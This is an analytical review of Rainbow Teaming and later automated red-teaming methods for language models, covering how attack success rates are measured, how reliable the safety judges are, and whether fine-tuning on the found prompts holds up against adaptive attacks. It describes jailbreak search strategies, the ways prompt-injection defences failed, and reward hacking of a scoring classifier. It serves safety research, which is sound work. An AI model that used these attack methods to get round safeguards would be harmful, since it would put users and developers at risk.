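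The results are compatible because they measure different abilities. Most of the gap comes from the task rather than a stricter evaluator, since the success rate judged by Llama Guard was 95% in the main experiment but 6.6% here, even with four tries per prompt. In the main experiment, a prompt in the "criminal planning" cells could concern any crime and ask for any kind of text, and the search kept whichever prompt drew the worst response. One archive contains a request for a melodic ode to pickpocketing. A model that writes the ode has arguably produced unsafe text, even though the ode wouldn't teach anyone how to steal.

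The benchmark requires each response to exhibit a specific behaviour. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their undirected search is less likely to find a prompt that elicits a given behaviour, which they say also makes it less useful to criminals. The benchmark grid was also ten times larger, so each cell would receive a tenth of the attempts if the total stayed the same.

The choice of evaluator accounts for the remaining eightfold difference, between 66 and 8. To choose a classifier, the benchmark's developers asked three experts to label a set of prompts and responses. The experts agreed about 95% of the time. Llama Guard matched their majority verdict only 72% of the time, and the developers chose Llama-3-70B, which performed about as well as GPT-4. They also forbid attackers to use the chosen classifier during an attack, to prevent the kind of overfitting that the score-based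 version of Rainbow Teaming showed.

This favours the lower count but doesn't prove it correct. A 72% match doesn't show whether Llama Guard flags too much or too little, and Samvelyan and colleagues had given it descriptions of the benchmark's behaviours, which may have changed its accuracy.

The benchmark's own classifier also counts some failed attacks as successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several evaluators with human labels on a set of responses that excluded refusals. The benchmark's classifier agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of responses, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful attacks according to those labels. If the same proportion held for Rainbow Teaming, about five of the eight successes would be real. This is only a rough estimate, because the proportion depends on the responses tested.

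### How far do the evaluators agree with people?

Samvelyan and colleagues checked their evaluators. Four authors labelled 100 responses without knowing what attack success rate to expect or which archives the responses came from. On average, they called 70% of the responses unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard.

| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 83% |
| A person and GPT-4 | 81% |
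| A person and Llama Guard | 78% |
| GPT-4 and Llama Guard | 79% |

*Rainbow Teaming* concludes that the two models' labels are a good substitute for human labels. The models agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with one another, but this is a low standard because raters can often agree by chance. If a person labelled 70% of responses unsafe at random and GPT-4 did the same for 66%, they would still agree about 56% of the time.

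People may have agreed less here than on the benchmark partly because they were answering a different question. The benchmark's experts judged whether an attack had produced a named behaviour, while the authors judged whether a response violated a general list of harms. GPT-4 had to apply an even broader standard, flagging "any language that could be considered offensive, harmful, illegal, or inappropriate" on ten topics. A response can meet that description without helping anyone do harm.

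How much do such errors distort an ASR? Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a simple formula. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of unsafe responses that the evaluator flags, and FPR the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. Then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems each give unsafe responses half the time, and the evaluator judges about 80% of each system's responses correctly. For the first system, it catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, so the expected attack success rate (ASR) is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the expected ASR is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the evaluator makes different mistakes on it.

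We can try the formula with numbers from Rainbow Teaming's human check. GPT-4 flagged 66 responses, the average annotator flagged 70, and they disagreed about 19. So GPT-4 must have missed about 11.5 responses that the annotator thought unsafe and flagged about 7.5 that the annotator thought safe, which gives a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 25%. With those rates, an archive in which every response was unsafe would have an expected ASR of 84%, below the reported 92%.

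Therefore, either GPT-4's error rates were different on the main archives, or 100 responses were too few to estimate them. The rates may plausibly have differed because the sample mixed archives from two model sizes and included some that the search had built against the safety system prompt. The check supports the view that both evaluators' judgments were broadly sensible, but it can't establish how close the 92% is to the rate human judges would have found on the same archives.

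### More attempts, more false alarms

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It audited four automated safety judges, including a later version of Llama Guard, using five kinds of attack on four open models. On 2,746 responses, half of which people had rated harmful, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This excluded most of the plain refusals that any classifier gets right and left harder cases. The selection probably explains much of the contrast with *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, where StrongREJECT matched human labels 89.5% of the time.

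The audit also found that, of the 6,642 responses StrongREJECT had flagged, people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. The selection does not explain this away. Part of the cause is that the more responses an attack produces, the more likely the judge is to flag at least one wrongly. An attack called Best-of-N, for example, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and succeeds if the judge flags one response. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Human ratings also showed no consistent increase in harmfulness as the attacks continued optimising.

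Rainbow Teaming was not one of the five attacks, but it also makes many attempts and uses a model to choose which ones to keep. A run has 2,000 rounds with 16 to 32 new prompts in each, which produces 32,000 to 64,000 candidates, or hundreds for each of the 100 cells. Any of these candidates could be kept because the Judge mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one.

The design offers some protection because the evaluators that calculate the ASR are separate from the model that picks the winners, and the score-based experiment shows why that separation matters. The separation is incomplete for Llama Guard, because the search also uses its scores to choose which cells to work on, favouring those where attacks have had less success. Separate models can also make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with people,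 so the 79% agreement between GPT-4 and Llama Guard is weaker confirmation than it would be if their errors were independent.

### What is 92% a percentage of?

Even with a perfect evaluator, we would still need to know what the ASR counts. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft point out that the name is misleading, because researchers usually report the share of goals that an attacker achieves, not the share of attacks that work. An attacker can therefore raise the rate by making more attempts at each goal.

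Their main example is a published comparison on Llama 2-chat 13B in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The method with 89% had generated 392 responses for each harmful request and needed only one success, while its rival had a single response to succeed with. If a request works just 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The comparison therefore gives very little evidence about which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and sent each one, undisguised, to Llama 2-chat 7B 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study scored 88% on the same model, and most scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the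 figures are only roughly comparable, but simply repeating the requests succeeded almost as often as the best attack.

Some of the 160 requests were not harmful. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which no reasonable reading of a company's rules would forbid. Rainbow Teaming avoids part of this problem because its evaluators label the responses instead of assuming that any answer to a listed request is harmful.

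Rainbow Teaming's 92% success rate is the share of cells in which the best prompt out of several hundred attempts drew a response that GPT-4 classified as unsafe. It does not measure how likely a hostile prompt is to work, let alone how likely an ordinary conversation is to go wrong. It is also not comparable to the 3.7% that Perez and colleagues reported for their simplest method, because that figure counted every question the attacker wrote. If they had kept only 100 of their 18,444 successful questions, their success rate would have been 100%.

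Comparisons within the Rainbow Teaming paper are more reliable. The versions with and without stepping stones attacked the same model, filled the same grid and used the same evaluator, so a difference in ASR probably reflects a difference in the search. The gap between 92% for the Llama models and 98% for Mistral and Vicuna is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 may make different mistakes on different models' responses, and the 100-response check covered only Llama 2. The transfer results are better evidence that the Llama models were more resistant, because the gap between 1% and 64% is too large for evaluator error alone to explain.

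Chouldechova and colleagues do not extend their criticism to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure. Such red-teaming does not require a success rate, and a developer can read all 100 responses in an archive and decide which are harmful without relying on a classifier.

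## Does training on the prompts it finds make a language model more robust?

Samvelyan and colleagues designed Rainbow Teaming to find failures and produce training data. A developer can pair each successful prompt with a refusal and train the model on the pairs. After they trained Llama 2-chat 7B this way, held-out prompts of the same kind almost never succeeded, but a new search against the trained model still succeeded in 39% of the archive's cells.

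### The fine-tuning experiment

The researchers ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives and 1,500 prompts. They used 12 archives for training and kept three for testing. They had the larger Llama 2-chat 70B write a refusal for each training prompt, using a system prompt they had written for the purpose. They then trained the 7B model on the prompts and refusals with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

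| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on the 300 held-out prompts, by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| ASR on the 300 held-out prompts, by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| ASR of PAIR on the JailbreakBench behaviours | 14% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Reward-model score for safety | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Reward-model score for helpfulness | 0.518 | 0.513 |
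| ASR of a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |

After training, GPT-4 flagged one of 300 replies and Llama Guard flagged two. Evaluator errors can hardly explain such a large drop. GPT-4 may have wrongly flagged about a quarter of the safe responses in the earlier human check, but it can't have done so here, presumably because plain refusals are easy to recognise.

The safety score, measured on a different set of hostile prompts that Anthropic had released, rose by only 0.014. It may have had little room to improve, since Meta had already used that data in Llama 2's RLHF training.

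The PAIR result is the main evidence that the training helped against a different method of attack, but PAIR's success rate before the training was only 14%. That figure appears to be the 14 prompts that Llama Guard counted as successful in the earlier comparison, divided by the benchmark's 100 behaviours. The benchmark's own classifier counted only one success, so by that measure there was almost nothing to reduce. Samvelyan and colleagues also don't say whether they ran PAIR again on the trained model or replayed its old prompts. Replaying them would be a much easier test to pass.

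### Why 0.3% and 39% are both right

The 0.3% measures how well known attacks, which a search developed against the model before this training, still work on the trained model. The 39% measures how often a search succeeds when it can test prompts on the trained model itself and improve them over 2,000 rounds. This is closer to what happens when an attacker notices that the known attacks have stopped working and looks for others.

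The held-out prompts were also similar to the training prompts. Every archive fills the same 100 cells, so for each test prompt the model had trained on 12 others with the same risk category and attack style. This is like testing an agent on new levels of a familiar kind in Raileanu's work on games. A harder test would be to train the model on nine attack styles and test it on the tenth.

The transfer results show that a model can resist old prompts and still be vulnerable to new ones. Mistral's prompts almost never worked on Llama 2, yet a direct search broke it in more than 90% of cells. The held-out prompts are a stricter test than Mistral's, because they had already broken the same model before its extra training. But they were still built to attack that earlier version of the model.

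The fall from 92% to 39% is therefore the better measure of the gain. The same search, with the same number of rounds, found a successful prompt for fewer than half as many cells. Both figures are shares of cells, not of hostile prompts.

Giving Llama 2 its original safety instructions, with no extra training, came fairly close to matching fine-tuning. The search then reached a 51% success rate as measured by GPT-4, compared with 39% after fine-tuning. This comparison assumes that GPT-4 also measured the 39%, as the shared starting point of 92% suggests.

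### What about harmless questions?

Fine-tuning could also make the model refuse too many harmless requests, the side effect that led Meta to withdraw those instructions. All 1,200 training examples taught the model to refuse, and a model that refused everything would score 0% on every attack in the table.

Samvelyan and colleagues do not report testing whether the trained model refuses harmless questions. Their other results rule out a model that refuses everything, since such a model would score poorly in mathematics and helpfulness. They attribute the small drop in helpfulness to training only on hostile prompts, and expect that mixing in ordinary helpful examples would remove it.

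Ordinary questions are a weak test of whether a model refuses harmless requests, though, because Llama 2 refused harmless prompts far more often when they looked dangerous. Rainbow Teaming's prompts use role play, slang and misspellings, so a model trained to refuse them might also refuse harmless requests from a novelist or a poor speller. Testing the model on harmless requests in the same ten styles would show whether it does.

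### Use in Llama 3

Mikayel Samvelyan's October 2024 doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, is the source of the claim that Rainbow Teaming helped make Llama 3 safer. By then, Meta had connected Llama 3 to Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger, so the method may have influenced products with a very large audience.

The claim appears without figures in the thesis's impact statement, where a doctoral candidate explains why the work matters. The Rainbow Teaming paper still describes using the method during fine-tuning as a future opportunity. Llama 3 showed no extra resistance in the main experiment, but the method may still have helped, because a model can learn from one set of prompts and remain vulnerable to others found by a new search. To measure the method's contribution, Meta would need to compare Llama 3 with a version trained without Rainbow Teaming's prompts.

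### Which kind of training carries over to unfamiliar inputs?

Raileanu had already helped to study, for ordinary tasks, whether what a model learns from SFT carries over to inputs unlike its training examples. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared SFT with RLHF on how well the resulting models handle unfamiliar inputs and how varied their outputs are. Robert Kirk led the project and ran most of the experiments. Raileanu, the last-listed author, advised on its direction, experiment design, programming and writing. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

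They compared models from three points in the usual training process, all based on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA:

- SFT alone.
- Best-of-N, in which the SFT model writes 16 replies and a reward model picks the best.
- RLHF, starting from the SFT model.

Best-of-N uses the reward model without any reinforcement learning, so it helps to show which of the two causes a given effect. In RLHF, the reward for giving reply *y* to input *x* was

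*R*(*x*, *y*) = *RM*(*x*, *y*) − β × *KL*

*RM* is the reward model's score. *KL* measures how far the model's choice of replies has moved from that of the SFT model it started as, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. With β at 0.05, the value they used, a reply with an RM of 2 and a KL of 10 gets a reward of 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5.

The first task was to summarise Reddit posts. Kirk and colleagues tested the models outside their training distribution by giving them news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The second task was to follow written instructions, for which they used two unfamiliar test sets. One is AlpacaEval, a mixture of public collections. The other is Sequential Instructions, a harder set they built themselves, in which each request contains several steps. One request is for a summary of the Cold War, its outcome and its significance today.

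GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer, and a model's score was the share of comparisons it won. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A model that won 50% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles would have a gap of 20 points.

RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test set, familiar or not. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar test sets favoured RLHF less clearly. In summarisation, the gap was about the same for all three methods, so RLHF did better on news articles mainly because it was already better on Reddit posts. The gap was also about the same on AlpacaEval, although when GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5% higher there than on familiar instructions. RLHF had a much smaller gap than SFT only on Sequential Instructions, the test set that differed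 most from the familiar ones.

Best-of-N did better than RLHF at summarising but worse at following instructions. It needs a reward model that also works on unfamiliar inputs. The summarisation reward model still worked on unfamiliar news articles, where it picked the summary that people preferred 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for Reddit posts. People also agreed with one another less often about the news summaries, so the reward model may not have been any worse on them.

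A small comparison with human judgement weakens the result for summaries. Kirk and colleagues had people judge 25 inputs for each combination of model and test set:

| Share preferred to the reference summary | RLHF | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, by GPT-4 | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit posts, by people | 48% | 40% |
| News articles, by GPT-4 | 24% | 8% |
| News articles, by people | 30% | 30% |

They consider this good agreement because GPT-4's verdicts matched those of the human raters on 69% to 74% of individual cases. But on the unfamiliar news articles, GPT-4's ratings favored RLHF by 16 points, while the human ratings showed no preference. This sample of 25 inputs is too small to overturn the main result, but it doesn't support the claim that people would see RLHF's advantage on these articles.

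### The cost in variety

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues had each model summarise the same post 16 times, for 500 posts, and scored how much the 16 summaries differed. They called the average over all posts per-input diversity. For across-input diversity, they took one summary of each post and scored how much those differed from one another. They used three measures:

- The number of distinct words and short phrases, adjusted for length.
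- The difference in meaning, calculated from numerical representations of the sentences.
- Logical variety, which rises when the sentences contradict one another and falls when one implies another.

RLHF's per-input diversity was much lower than SFT's on the first two measures and not meaningfully different on the third. RLHF also had slightly lower across-input diversity, so its summaries of different posts were more alike. Kirk and colleagues call this the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes "mode collapse" across inputs. Best-of-N used the same kind of reward model and showed no such loss on the first two measures, so the reward model alone can't be the cause.

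When Kirk and colleagues raised β, both the model's performance and its per-input diversity fell, even though a higher β keeps the model closer to its more varied starting point.

The evidence for this trade-off comes from summarisation. Early tests on the instruction-following models found no meaningful differences in variety, which Kirk and colleagues attributed to using measures designed for short texts. They suspected that some trade-off is unavoidable, but that better methods could improve both sides of it. They said in their conference slides that whether RLHF or SFT is better depends on the case.

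Later work supports that cautious view. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also found that responses became steadily less varied during RLHF. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a modified version that produced more varied outputs than standard RLHF and scored higher on an unfamiliar benchmark, again with GPT-4 as the judge. This suggests at least part of the loss of variety comes from the standard method.

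SFT may also have more potential than the 2023 comparison suggests. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), ordinary SFT can compete with reinforcement learning and generalize to much harder tasks if the prompts are varied and the examples include the reasoning behind each answer. Rainbow Teaming supplies varied prompts, but its refusals were not designed to teach reasoning.

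Kirk and colleagues had no theory to explain their results. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), Li, Yi and colleagues later proved an upper limit on RLHF's generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that covers the relevant features well. Limits of this kind normally apply to new examples from the same source as the training data, so this one probably doesn't explain why RLHF did better on Sequential Instructions.

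None of these studies trained a model to resist attack, so they bear only indirectly on the fine-tuning experiment. They suggest that a developer who copies Samvelyan and colleagues' recipe should compare SFT with RLHF on attacks unlike those in the archive. The loss of variety matters more for a model that writes attacks than for one that refuses them, since refusals can all sound alike. Kirk and colleagues say SFT may be the better choice for red-teaming. Rainbow Teaming instead keeps its prompts varied by assigning each one a risk category and an attack style before a language model writes it, so the model's tendencies can't leave whole categories empty.

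### When the attacker adapts

Many later defences have shown the same contrast between old prompts and a new search. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences. Some protect against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its rules. Others protect against prompt injection, in which someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email.

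The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or general-purpose attack software with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. They used automated methods, including a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, much as in Rainbow Teaming. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

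| Kind of defence | Name | ASR of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
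| | Data Sentinel | every case tested |

The three defences based on training are closest to Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time when drawn from a fixed set and 96% of the time when adaptive, a much larger increase than the one from 0.3% to 39% in Rainbow Teaming. Circuit Breakers, the only one of the three aimed mainly at jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench behaviour tested.

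These results do not show that fine-tuning on Rainbow Teaming's prompts works better than these defences. Nasr and colleagues did not test it, and they warn that their 12 results are not comparable with one another because they followed each defence's original test procedure. Their attackers also pursued specified goals and, in some cases, knew how the defence worked. The search that reached 39% counted any unsafe reply within a category as a success and was not adapted to get around the new training.

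Samvelyan and colleagues did at least attack their trained model again, and a developer learns far more from that than from the 0.3% alone. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, though, a defence should face the strongest attacker available, which an automated search often is not. In their tests on a selected set of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The cells that Rainbow Teaming failed to fill on its second attempt may therefore still be unsafe.

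This standard is deliberately severe. Nasr and colleagues asked whether a determined attacker can break a defence at all, regardless of the time or money required. A defence that fails their test can still stop casual misuse, as they say of filters. Fine-tuning that makes the known prompts useless and the search for new ones less productive may be worthwhile for the same reason, as long as nobody presents the 0.3% as the model's risk under attack.

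Samvelyan and colleagues expected further gains from alternating between search and training over several rounds, but they did not test this. Research on image classifiers gives some reason for optimism. According to Nasr and colleagues, training classifiers on a fixed set of prepared attacks failed once attackers adapted. Generating new attacks against the current model throughout training did produce meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. For Rainbow Teaming, those kinds would be the hundred combinations of risk and style that people chose before the search began.

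## How have later researchers changed or challenged this way of red-teaming?

Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge four limits of Rainbow Teaming. People have to fix the categories in advance, each cell holds only one prompt, a run needs a lot of computing power, and the search is poor at eliciting one particular behaviour. Later researchers have worked on all four, some by modifying the search and others by replacing it with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Several report large gains over Rainbow Teaming, but their size often depends on the evaluator and on how well the researchers could run the original method.

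### Memory, filters and scores

When Rainbow Teaming finds a better prompt for a cell, it discards the old one. In *Ruby Teaming*, Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024) gave each cell a memory of its last three successful prompts, each with a language model's critique of how well it worked. The Mutator, the model that rewrites prompts, reads these before its next attempt. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 54%, in their own run of Rainbow Teaming, to 74%.

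The two methods shared a target, a Mutator and an evaluator, so the comparison between them is fair. But 54% is far below the 95% that Samvelyan and colleagues reported on the same target with an earlier version of Llama Guard. Toh and colleagues could not reproduce the original results, and they attribute this mainly to their Mutator, a model one-tenth the size of the one Samvelyan and colleagues used.

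Two of the eleven risk categories account for more than half of the improvement. Success on specialised advice, such as medical or legal, rose from 0% to 70%, and on privacy from 30% to 90%. The two measures of variety rose only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.95 and from 0.87 to 0.90. Both reflect how evenly the successes are spread across risk categories, so they don't show whether the prompts became more varied.

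The same group then changed how the search chooses between candidates. Pala, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Ferret*, had the Mutator write several candidates per round, discarded any that didn't fit the assigned risk category, and kept the one that scored as most harmful. They tried several ways of scoring, including Llama Guard 2 and a reward model that they had trained for the purpose. With the reward model, they report a 95% ASR on Llama 2, which is 46 points above their run of Rainbow Teaming. The gain almost disappears when GPT-4 does the evaluating:

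| Method | Llama 2, by Llama Guard 2 | Llama 2, by GPT-4 | Llama 3, by Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% | 60% | 90% |
| Rainbow Teaming with the category filter | 89% | 81% | 92% | 80% |
| Ferret, scoring with Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% |
| Ferret, scoring with the reward model | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% |

Only Llama Guard 2 requires the response to be unsafe under the assigned category, so the small Mutator evidently wrote prompts that drew unsafe responses but often belonged in a different cell. This reduced the archive's variety much more than its ability to draw unsafe responses, and it probably explains part of the low baseline in *Ruby Teaming*. The category filter alone accounted for 40 of the 46 points.

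The third row shows reward hacking, which Samvelyan and colleagues had also found when Llama Guard's score guided the search. Using the reward model largely avoided this problem.

Ferret reached a 75% attack success rate in 112 minutes of computing time, compared with 202 for Rainbow Teaming with the filter. The saving was smaller at 90%, which Ferret reached in 299 minutes compared with 352, or 15% less time. Its prompts also worked slightly better on models other than the one each archive was built against, succeeding about 43% of the time, compared with 39% for Rainbow Teaming with the filter and 31% without it.

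### More than one prompt per cell

An archive of 100 prompts is small for training data. A developer can easily enlarge it by rewriting the prompts that succeeded. Toh and colleagues had GPT-4 turn 81 successful prompts into 271 new ones, 61% of which worked.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changed the archive so that each cell can hold many prompts. A small version of Llama Guard 3 estimates the probability that the response to each new prompt is unsafe, and every prompt that scores above 0.6 stays in its cell. Rainbow Teaming instead compares pairs of responses, which would take a lot of computation in a crowded cell. Checking 20 new prompts against 100 stored ones would take 2,000 comparisons, while scoring the new prompts takes 20 evaluations.

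In their abstract, Dang and colleagues report 10,418 prompts instead of 100 and an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.55% instead of 54.36% on Ministral-8B, a small Mistral model. The 10,418 prompts come from a version of the method that keeps every prompt above the threshold, and the 95.55% comes from another version that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. The version that keeps more prompts also had a higher ASR than Rainbow Teaming. But Dang and colleagues measured variety only for the version that keeps one prompt per cell, where it was about the same as Rainbow Teaming's, so their results do not show how much the 10,418 prompts differ from one another.

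The largest gap was on Google's Gemma 2 9B, where, with one set of starting prompts, Rainbow Teaming had an attack success rate of 2.84% and RainbowPlus had 89.04%. A small Llama Guard 3 model provides the score that guides RainbowPlus, and a larger one does the final evaluation. Dang and colleagues call the larger model independent, but Ferret's results suggest that a search can overfit to this kind of classifier. An evaluator from a different model family would be a better test.

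RainbowPlus, with its new archive, was faster than Rainbow Teaming on two of the four targets and slower on the other two.

Dang and colleagues also address Rainbow Teaming's difficulty in targeting specific behaviours. On HarmBench, which specifies the behaviours an attacker must elicit, they report an average attack success rate of 81.1% across 12 models, 3.9 percentage points above the best of nine rival methods, in about a ninth of the time. This suggests that a grid-based search can target specified behaviours, although such comparisons also depend on how many attempts each method makes.

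### Training the attacker instead

Rainbow Teaming leaves the attacking model unchanged and improves a collection of prompts. The rival approach trains the attacker with reinforcement learning, so that it can write new prompts without another search. Perez and colleagues found that attackers trained this way tend to repeat themselves. Researchers have since added a reward for novelty, much like the exploration bonuses in Raileanu's work on games.

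Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, all at OpenAI, split the problem into two steps:

1. A language model writes a long list of varied goals, each with a test of whether a response meets it.
2. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker to achieve those goals.

One harmless goal is to make the target model urge its user to exercise every day. Another model then reads the response and answers the question "Does this text urge daily exercise?" The probability of a yes becomes the attacker's reward. For attacks that seek unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues average this with the score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier:

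reward for success = 0.5 × *P*(goal met) + 0.5 × (moderation score)

If a response certainly meets the goal but has a moderation score of 0.2, the attacker gets a reward of 0.6. The attacker therefore has to pursue a particular goal, which an undirected search does poorly.

Even with varied goals, the attacker relied on a small set of tactics, though it scored well on the usual measures of variety. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it attack repeatedly, with access to its earlier attempts, and rewarded it both for succeeding and for using a new style. They report that the resulting attacks were effective and considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods.

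Some later researchers credit Rainbow Teaming with finding diverse attacks, but object that people have to do more work to specify the kinds of variety. Although this is a fair criticism, laying out those kinds in a grid lets a developer see which combinations the search has covered. A language model may generate a much longer list of goals, but a developer can't tell from the list what the model left out.

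Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, loosened the usual constraints on the attacker's training to allow more varied attacks. They report that their attacks were more varied than those of rival methods at several levels of success, and that models trained on them became more resistant than models trained on the rivals' attacks. The second result matters more to a developer, because finding varied attacks is useful mainly if it helps to prevent them.

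### Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained attackers by reinforcement learning and used a grid like Rainbow Teaming's to keep the attacks varied.

Wang and colleagues start by criticizing word-overlap measures such as Self-BLEU, since two prompts can have few words in common and still use the same trick. They instead define variety by the kind of harm in the response and the style of the prompt. Their grid combines 14 risk categories from Llama Guard 3 with 11 styles, making 154 cells. Ten of the styles come from Rainbow Teaming, and the eleventh is a plain request with no disguise.

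Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming uses almost the same axes as Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming puts each prompt in the Mutator's target cell, but Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming has two judges choose the cell. Llama Guard 3 identifies the kind of harm, and a general language model identifies the style. This guards against the mislabelling that *Ferret* exposed.

The same judges determine the reward. An attacker receives a category and a style, writes a prompt, and earns

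reward = *P*(right category) × *P*(right style) × *P*(unsafe response)

averaged over the target's responses. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is 0.36. A prompt that always draws an unsafe response but has only a 10% probability of being in the requested style can earn at most 0.1. The attacker therefore gains little by reusing one successful trick everywhere.

Wang and colleagues argue that a single attacker cannot cover the whole grid well, so they train four, each responsible for two or three styles. They divide the work by style because a style that works for one kind of harm usually works for others. Every 400 training steps, they evaluate the attackers and reassign the styles, giving each attacker in turn the remaining style it produces most often. The attackers also train partly on harmful prompts stored separately for each cell, which stops the easiest kinds of attack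 from crowding out the rest.

All four attackers are versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The comparison with other methods used three much larger models as targets. GFlowNets, the strongest earlier method in that comparison, trains an attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains an attacker only to maximize reward.

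The table gives each method's QD-score, which is the sum of the probabilities that the best prompt in each filled cell gets an unsafe response. The highest possible score is 154. The percentage in brackets is coverage, the share of cells that contain a prompt.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
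| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

The new method scored between 1.8 and 3.2 times as high as Rainbow Teaming with the same targets and judges. Much of the lead came from filling more cells. On Qwen, the best prompts in the filled cells averaged about 0.85 for Rainbow Teaming and 0.86 for the new method, so almost all of the difference there came from coverage. Coverage counts every filled cell, however weak its prompt. On Llama, 96% of cells contained a prompt, but those prompts scored only about 0.69 on average.

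The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less informative because the methods started from different data. Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming began with raw benchmark prompts, which covered 11% of the grid on Llama. The trained attackers began with prompts that PAIR had already improved, which covered 37%. Supervised training on the improved prompts, before any reinforcement learning, produced an attacker with a QD-score of 64.0, twice Rainbow Teaming's 32.1. Some of Rainbow Teaming's low coverage probably also comes from sorting its prompts by the judges' labels instead of its own.

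GFlowNets is a better comparison than Rainbow Teaming because it used the same improved data. The headline gains of 26% in QD-score and 28% in coverage match the average lead over GFlowNets, not over Rainbow Teaming.

Tests on smaller targets support each part of the design. Several attackers outperformed one even when trained with the same method as GFlowNets, and the grid of stored prompts and the new reward each improved the results further. The number of attackers mattered less. On Gemma, two attackers scored 91.3, four 93.9 and eight 99.6. Training took about 48 hours, compared with 112 for the two rival reinforcement-learning methods, because the attackers could train in parallel.

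Wang and colleagues recognised that their attackers might have overfitted to GPT-4.1, which judged style in the main experiment. They had another model relabel the styles, and their method still outperformed REINFORCE and GFlowNets on all three targets. But they kept the original safety scores from Llama Guard 3, which had also supplied the training reward, so the check supports the claim about variety of style more than the claim about harm.

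### Beyond a fixed list of styles

All the grid-based methods so far depend on attack styles that people listed beforehand. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) includes a table comparing automated methods, which lists Rainbow Teaming as generating and refining prompts, but not as adding new attacks or keeping a memory of past ones.

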